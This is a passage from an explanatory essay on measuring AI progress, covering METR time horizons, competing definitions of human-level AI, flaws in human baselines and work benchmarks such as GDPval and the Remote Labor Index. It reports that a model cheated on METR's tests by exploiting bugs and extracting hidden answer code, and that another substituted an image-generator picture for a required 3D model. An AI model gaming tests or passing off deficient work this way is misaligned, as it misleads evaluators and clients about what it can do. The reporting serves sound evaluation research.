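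Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or sooner if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. The estimate depends much more on the rate of growth than on any one model's horizon. In their example, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, AI reaches a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon was only half as long, but 4.8 years later if doubling takes twice as long.

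So far, horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. They grew about sixfold in the nine months or so after the paper appeared, while the trend would have given 2.4-fold growth. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February. A month's work is a little under four doublings from there, which would take about two years at the long-run rate or 11 months at the rate since 2024.

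*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the line to a full working year of 2,000 hours, while noting that the resulting dates are not forecasts of when AI will replace products. Such a horizon is hard to interpret because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. None of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a person, so the data can't show which.

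### Whose working time counts?

Someone who knows a project can work on it much faster than an equally skilled outsider. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job was to add simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts, which would be surprising if the job's length were measured by the maintainer's time rather than the contractor's.

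Overall, the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. If the same gap applied to Opus 4.6, its 12 hours of contractor work would take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. That would add 16 to 29 months to a forecast of when AI could replace the maintainer, assuming a seven-month doubling time. The comparison covers only four jobs and models from 2024, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

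METR paid the people it timed for up to eight hours per task, but applying its method to their results, including failures, gives them a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon difficult tasks and move on to others. Still, the result shows that an AI with an eight-hour horizon has not necessarily matched a person given eight hours.

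### The longest tasks

METR's estimates are least certain for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. After comparing its estimates with measured times on other tasks, METR concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too long, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its length was overestimated. One rough correction for noise in the estimates reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

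Near the end of the scale, better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. The few easy tasks it failed make the fitted curve shallower, so the curve drops below 50% success at a longer task length.

A few tasks can also change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for models in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Leaving out the public tasks in the newer set lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning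 tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact. METR researcher David Rein had warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." These problems affect the long-run trend less, because they can shift a horizon by a factor of two or three, while the horizons in the whole series range over a factor of more than 20,000.

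*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to avoid the cost of timing people by predicting human times from model performance. This could place many more tasks on the scale. But a time inferred from models' successes isn't independent evidence of how hard people find a task, so it can't be used to check whether the tasks people find harder are also harder for models.

In June 2026, cheating caused a larger problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated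 these attempts. METR considered neither figure reliable. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so the higher figure comes from extending the curve far beyond any task the model attempted.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a single mistake is irreversible or the situation changes while the agent works. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict.

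But models improved on messy tasks about as fast as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take humans less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. This supports using the trend to forecast progress on somewhat messier work, with a later date than for tidy work. It doesn't show whether the trend holds for work as messy as writing a research paper, since none of the tasks were that messy.

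The gap is larger between different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to tasks including self-driving and computer use. It found that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At the time, a model with a two-hour horizon in software might have had a horizon of only one to three minutes in visual computer use. Horizons in many of these fields showed similar exponential growth, so a forecaster may be able to reuse the method, but not the software figures.

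### Fifty per cent is not reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects that succeeding half the time is little evidence that anyone can rely on a system. METR agrees that a 50% horizon of four hours doesn't mean people can hand four-hour tasks to AI, and adds in its note that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile.

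The best reply is that horizons grow at about the same rate when a higher success rate is required. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 days for 50% horizons. If the rate is also similar at 99%, requiring more reliability makes the predicted dates later, but horizons still grow. The hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about two and a half minutes at 99%. Raising its 99% horizon to four hours would take between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years at seven months each.

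That reply relies on evidence only for success rates up to 80%, and the 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, because METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against treating the 50% horizon as a description of what AI can do unsupervised, but weaker against using it to measure how fast AI is improving.

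The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that agents do worse on longer tasks simply because there are more chances to make a fatal mistake, as with long sums. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he considers an agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires. Its success rate would halve each time the task length grew by a fixed amount. An agent with a 50% chance of success at four hours would have a 25% chance at eight hours and about 6% at 16, while the logistic curve in the earlier example gives 33% and 20%.

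Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it about a third. Failures also depend heavily on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had carried a 50% risk of failure, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

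Ord's idea could still be right if each task has its own failure rate. Combining tasks an agent almost always completes with tasks it almost always fails would produce a shallower curve, like the one in the data. METR tried a more flexible version in which the failure rate can change with the length of the task. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did, so the data don't show which curve is right. They do suggest that rerunning an agent on a task it failed will often produce another failure, which limits what a user can gain from repeated attempts.

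### After the chart

METR had already described its tasks as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the chart as ending with Mythos Preview in May. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

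One of the five tasks for Opus 5.5 was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has also used the speedrun to test a measure based on money instead of time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.8, was a speedup of about 1.5%.

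The new measure includes the cost of running experiments and isn't simply pass or fail, but it still needs a human figure for comparison. METR interviewed two of the competition's most active contributors and asked Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, per 1% speedup, which METR calls very uncertain. People spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work.

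## What "human level" measures

METR's time horizons at least specify whose working time counts. People who claim that AI has reached "human level", or will by a certain year, often don't say which humans they mean. AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all define AGI by comparison with humans. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average of everyone, or many people together. The definitions also differ in which tasks they cover, since OpenAI's refers to "economically valuable work" and Google's to "cognitive tasks". Two forecasters who expect much the same machines can therefore disagree by decades about when AI will reach human level.

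### Which people, and which tasks?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by analysing which mental test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, long-term memory storage and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its limbs or sensors, and professional know-how because no single adult has the combined skills of every profession. They call AI that could replace nearly all workers "economy-level" and treat it as a separate milestone.

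Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a similar framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, but some of their ten abilities are different. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), and would measure speed separately. They would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of the sample the AI beats on each ability. They think an AI above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They illustrate this with hypothetical systems and have not scored a real one.

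An earlier DeepMind proposal, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sets a higher bar by comparing AI with people who have the relevant skill. It rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can perform. A "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Higher levels require the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally outperforming every human. The proposal rated the general systems of around 2024 only as "emerging", one level below competent. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects that this scheme classes systems as either narrow or general, and proposes five degrees of breadth instead.

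Forecasting surveys tend to define human level by performance at work. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

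| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | All of ten mental abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education, from the median upwards | All of ten partly different abilities |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" | The median skilled adult | Most tasks, with physical ones optional |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
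| AI Impacts | Human workers, on both quality and cost | Every task |

Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it called high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the definitions don't explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps the word "task" made respondents picture something small, like folding laundry, rather than the work of a surgeon.

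Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) at 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI excludes most physical work, which should make it easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition, yet the dates are no earlier.

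### One system, several dates

The choice of definition matters most when a system's abilities are uneven. For example, a hypothetical system might have five abilities that each improve by 10 points a year, scored like an IQ test so that the median adult gets 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points.

| Ability | Score now | Score in four years | People who would score that high |
|---|---|---|---|
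| General knowledge | 160 | 200 | Fewer than one person alive |
| Mathematics | 145 | 185 | 1 in 140 million |
| Reasoning | 120 | 160 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Vision | 95 | 135 | 1 in 100 |
| Long-term memory | 60 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

The average score is already 116, so a forecaster who goes by the average would say the system passed human level more than a year and a half ago. A forecaster who wants every ability at the adult median would wait four years for its memory to catch up. The wait would be nearly six years if every ability had to reach the 90th percentile, and seven and a half for the 99th.

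When the system's memory becomes ordinary, its knowledge and mathematics are far beyond any ordinary person's. The term "human-level" would describe only its worst ability. (A score of 200 means little on a real test, since there is nobody to calibrate it against.) The example assumes that all abilities improve at the same rate, but developers may work hardest on the weakest one. Even if the system's knowledge did not improve in those four years, though, it would still know more than all but one person in 30,000.

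Being at least average at everything is also rarer than it sounds. If the ten abilities in Burnell and colleagues' framework were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, the share would be about one in 11. An AI that just passed the median on all ten would be a better all-rounder than most adults in the sample.

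Real profiles are at least as uneven as the invented one. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with the same zero and have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ways of combining such scores, which differ in how heavily they penalise weak spots. GPT-5's ten scores have a plain average of 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition strictly, as requiring parity with a well-educated adult on every ability, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail it.

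The result of a test can also depend on how much help the system may have. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two workarounds that can hide a weakness. A developer can make up for missing long-term memory by feeding the model a huge amount of text with each request, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use, and to give the human sample the same tools. They admit that when an AI looks up a historical date, the test measures its searching and not its memory. The same product could therefore fail a memory test under Hendrycks's approach and pass one under Burnell's.

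### How wide is the human range?

An AI with uneven abilities reaches human level at different times on different tasks, and forecasters also disagree about how long it takes to get from the bottom of the human range to the top on any one task. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a line that also included mice and chimpanzees, he thought, the two men would be almost at the same point, because their brains and genes are nearly the same. This suggests that an AI that matched an ordinary person would pass Einstein very soon after.

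AI Impacts used records of several tasks to estimate how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner's level to better than any human. Go programs took more than 30 years and StarCraft programs about 20. Image recognition programs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on a standard set of photographs.

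So in some skills the human range is wide enough to occupy researchers for a whole career. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about brains, because a small difference between two brains, combined with a lot of practice, can make a large difference in results, as chess ratings show. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much against them, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Beginners are often rated around 900. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, peaked at 2882. The best programs are rated about 3,600, though on separate lists that are only roughly comparable with human ratings. By this measure, Carlsen should score some 90,000 times as many points as a beginner, and the best program about 60 times as many as Carlsen.

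*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because humans are bad at it and a program that beats him is not hard to write. Chess ratings partly support this. The best programs are rated well above Carlsen, but the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is nearly three times as large as the gap between Carlsen and those programs.

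The time taken to cross the range depends on the speed of progress as well as the range's width. Chess programs gained 2,000 rating points in 50 years, or 40 points a year, when few people worked on them and computers were slow. Developers now increase the effective computing behind language models roughly tenfold each year, so the old records probably overstate how long a similar crossing would take today. AI Impacts' list is also weighted towards games, which have long records because researchers began working on them early.

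A system with uneven abilities can take longer to cross the human range, even if that range is narrow. In the invented profile, each ability takes six years to go from 100, the median, to 160, an exceptional score. General knowledge passed 100 six years ago, and memory will not reach 160 for another ten years. The system as a whole therefore takes 16 years to cross the range, and people will argue throughout about whether it has reached human level.

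### What is wrong with human baselines

Any of these comparisons needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated sample of people on the test the AI takes. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had produced them. A later version, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, concludes that the methods in use are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the many claims of "super-human" performance. Romero and colleagues (2026), who propose a remedy, list some of the faults that the review found: researchers often test a small group of whoever is available, give the people and the model different questions, and report no margin of error.

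The missing margin of error can be large. Suppose ten people take a test and average 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for the population they represent could plausibly be ten points higher or lower, so a model that scores 88% has not clearly beaten that average, though headline writers would probably call it superhuman.

The choice of sample can matter even more. On GPQA's graduate science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, and leading models had reached 85% to 88% by the time Romero and colleagues wrote. Members of the public would do far worse than the experts, so a model could be "above human level" compared with the public for years before it caught up with the people who wrote the questions. Motivation matters too, as METR found when its payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks. In some tests, the human figure does not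 represent any one person's performance. ARC-AGI-2 contains only puzzles that at least two people had solved, but that does not mean any one person could solve them all.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want to replace these scattered samples with a single reference group, everyone alive. They define the difficulty level of a question as

level = −log_B(share of the world population who succeed),

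where B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one below. A question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 100 can answer is at level 2. With about eight billion people alive, a question that exactly one of them could answer would be at level 9.9. An AI's level on an ability would then show how rare its performance is among people, and the unit would be the same for every ability.

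Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore collected questions from five sources with known success rates, then asked language models to estimate the success rate for the whole world. One question, from an international test of 15-year-olds, asks how fast a man walks, given a formula linking his steps per minute to the length of his pace. Nineteen per cent of the students solved it. The researchers prompted the models to allow for differences in schooling between countries, what adults forget after leaving school, mental decline in old age and other factors, and to finish with a percentage.

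As a check on the method, the models predicted a known result. They were given the success rate of one group on a question, such as younger people or one country's students, and estimated the rate for everyone who had taken the test. On a set of short verbal and number puzzles, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their estimates had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the true rates. This was better than assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup, which gave an average error of 7 points.

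On TIMSS, the school mathematics and science test, the models' estimates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, while the unadjusted results of single countries had an average correlation of 0.83. A researcher would have ranked the questions better by using one country's unadjusted results instead of the models' estimates. The models did reasonably well for a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, with a correlation of about 0.59. For another group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02.

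Romero and colleagues regard this as a useful measure of cultural distance and expect better models to close the gap. It is still a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world, since most people live outside the countries where it works. Calibrating the scale is also harder than the check, because the models have to extrapolate from schoolchildren to all of humanity rather than from part of a group to the whole group. There are no data to show whether they succeeded.

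The researchers then compared their estimates with ADeLe's 18 difficulty scales, which used the rule of thumb that a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below. The new estimates suggest that this factor of ten varies a lot between abilities. It is about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going up three levels therefore cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 130 in knowledge, but only by about half in spatial reasoning. If an AI were at level 4 on both, far fewer people would match its knowledge than its spatial reasoning. Some of these factors are based on few questions, and for social cognition, questions rated at higher levels even appeared to be easier.

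According to Romero and colleagues, once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in its other abilities. GPT-5's score of nine out of ten for general knowledge in Hendrycks and colleagues' test is consistent with this. But Romero and colleagues publish no table of AI systems' levels on the new scale, so it is unclear how big the difference is or which systems it applies to.

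They acknowledge that taking the whole world as the reference group also has an odd result. The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI can reach its average more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the group only sets the scale, much as the size of the Earth once set the length of the metre. Students, engineers or any other group can then be placed on it. Anyone claiming "human level" would then at least have to specify which people they mean.

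### Has AI already got there?

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they judge general intelligence by its breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either. They also do not require a human way of thinking or a body, and mention that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

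Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation, including passing the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that models meet the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, since hardly any people meet it.

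Their rule of asking no more of a machine than of a person is a sensible guard against anthropocentric bias, but people differ mostly in their specialised abilities and share the ordinary ones. Some adults can't do calculus and others can't cook, but nearly all can remember what they did last week, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, though few people would call that person's abilities typical of human level.

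Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give a longer version of the reply that they published in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, as success on tests. In one comparison they cite, people often withheld judgment about news sources when the evidence was mixed, while language models gave confident verdicts. (Marcus is also one of the co-authors of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, under which GPT-5 was a little over halfway.)

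Parts of their case soon became outdated. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and with novelty, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete much of ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. They also cite Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on the economy, which Erdil had criticised for assuming that AI would stay much as it was in 2024. Their complaint about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a system can handle many new situations and still fail unpredictably in some.

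Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general, so matching it can't make a machine general. They say evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they can't do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has enough of these, and that with limited time and memory a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

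Both sides could accept all of this and still disagree about what to call it, but their practical disagreement is over what developers should aim for. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems will win, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best at every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. It doesn't rule out one system doing well at the problems people care about, and language models already do many jobs that used to need separate programs.

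In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns a new task. This avoids having to test a system on everything at once, and it would not penalise a machine for lacking a human ability that nobody needs. But the first half of the definition still uses humans as a reference point. To apply it, someone has to decide which human tasks are important and establish a baseline for how well people do them.

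## What a human test shows when a machine takes it

A human baseline is a measure of how people score on a test, but examiners usually want to predict something else from the score, such as how a candidate will do in a job. They can do this because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and because nearly everyone has the ordinary abilities that exams leave out, but either assumption may not be true of language models.

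### Why examiners can learn so much from one exam

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared English schoolchildren's marks in several subjects. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even Classics and musical ability correlated at 0.63. Spearman explained the pattern with a single general factor, now called *g*. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in hundreds of sets of test results, and a general factor usually accounts for a little under half of the differences between people on a varied set of tests. Chatbot users seem to expect the same correlations from a machine.

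An employer can turn a correlation into a prediction:

predicted job performance = r × test score,

where r is the correlation between the two, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues put r at about 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, well below the older estimate of 0.51. A candidate two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, would then be about 0.6 standard deviations above average at work, or better than 73% of colleagues. So an outstanding test result predicts a fairly good employee.

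Much of an employer's confidence in someone who passes a test comes from abilities that hardly vary between people. A client who hires an animator on the strength of a portfolio doesn't check whether the animator will send the whole video, because almost every animator would. A statistician studying animators would never find this ability, since correlations come only from differences between people. Correlations therefore can't be used to identify the shared abilities a job depends on, and an examiner would need to add those abilities to the test before giving it to a machine.

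### Correlated scores across models

Language models' scores share a general factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the rest. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025 on harder benchmarks, with general capability as the main dimension in the scores. On a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at tasks that require acting over many steps but weaker at mathematics and vision. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would make little sense if the scores didn't rise together.

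The general factor may have a different cause in models than in people. Between the ages of six and twelve, children get better at both reading and arithmetic, so a sample of mixed ages would show a strong correlation between the two skills even if they were unrelated among ten-year-olds. Collections of models also mix small with large and old with new. Developers have improved most abilities at once by training larger models on more data, which would produce a general factor whether or not the abilities depend on each other.

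Whatever its cause, the factor is good evidence of which of two models is better, but much weaker evidence of how well either will do at something new. Suppose five successive models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a law exam, and can complete 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of a law firm's work. The correlation between exam and work is perfect, yet the best model still can't do 95% of the work. A lawyer who scored 90% could do much more, because the lawyers who set the standard for the exam can all do the ordinary parts of the job.

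*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### From expert-written tasks to freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, are meant to test models on paid work. In both, expert judges compare an AI's output with a professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares them with a third test, APEX-Agents, in which an AI marks the answers against a checklist.

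| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations | 480 tasks that experts wrote for banking, consulting and law | 240 projects that freelancers had already sold |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short text answers | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
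| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro's work beat the professional's 60% of the time and tied 14%. A reader might have concluded from that result alone that AI could already do most office work, or from the RLI alone that it could do almost none.

Brand and Burnham suggest that RLI scores were so low because the projects take people longer and because models are worse with images and video than with text. Length now looks like the weaker explanation. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that the models did no worse on the longer ones. The models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art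 that would take a person hours.

The gap has narrowed quickly. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the RLI, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports a leaderboard from 10 November on which Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor. That gain can't be compared with a completion rate, so February's 74% and 4% remain the clearest side-by-side figures, although the 4% is badly out of date.

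The early failures on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* were often ones that an examiner of people wouldn't think to look for. Of the failed projects, 45.6% contained work of amateur quality, but 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. In 14.8% the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next, a mistake that even a weak human designer doesn't usually make. The percentages overlap because a project could fail in several ways.

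In July, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom for one client's brief. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was untextured and malformed. Someone who marked only the picture might have passed the work, because a person who hands in a good rendering has normally built a good 3D model.

The Center for AI Safety had a related problem when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI judge to agree with people about older models, then applied it to newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still put the models in nearly the right order, so, as with the law firm, the ranking carried over to new cases but the level didn't.

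Even GDPval and the RLI leave out much ordinary work, because the worker gets all the necessary information at once and never has to ask the client a question. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, covers eleven valuable fields, and the best model scored 12%. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the finance tasks require the model to find facts among about 2,000 files from an invented takeover, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Models have done well on professional exams in both fields. A junior associate might also fail many of the tasks within the eight hours allowed, so the zeros are better evidence that models find it hard to locate the facts than that people would do much better.

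### When a failure is misleading

The opposite error, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, is to conclude from a machine's failure that it lacks an ability. Their article, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, relies on the distinction between performance on a test and underlying competence. Psychologists often define competence as knowledge, but Millière and Rathkopf define it as computational capacity so that critics can't accuse them of assuming a program knows things.

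Researchers who study people consider both that someone may pass a test without the ability it measures and that someone may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models consider almost only the first possibility. These researchers ask whether a success was due to luck or memorisation, but take a failure to show that the model lacks the ability. The failure may instead be due to an auxiliary factor, which is something that affects the result but isn't part of what the test is meant to measure. For example, an animal may fail the mirror test of self-recognition because it doesn't care about the mark on its face.

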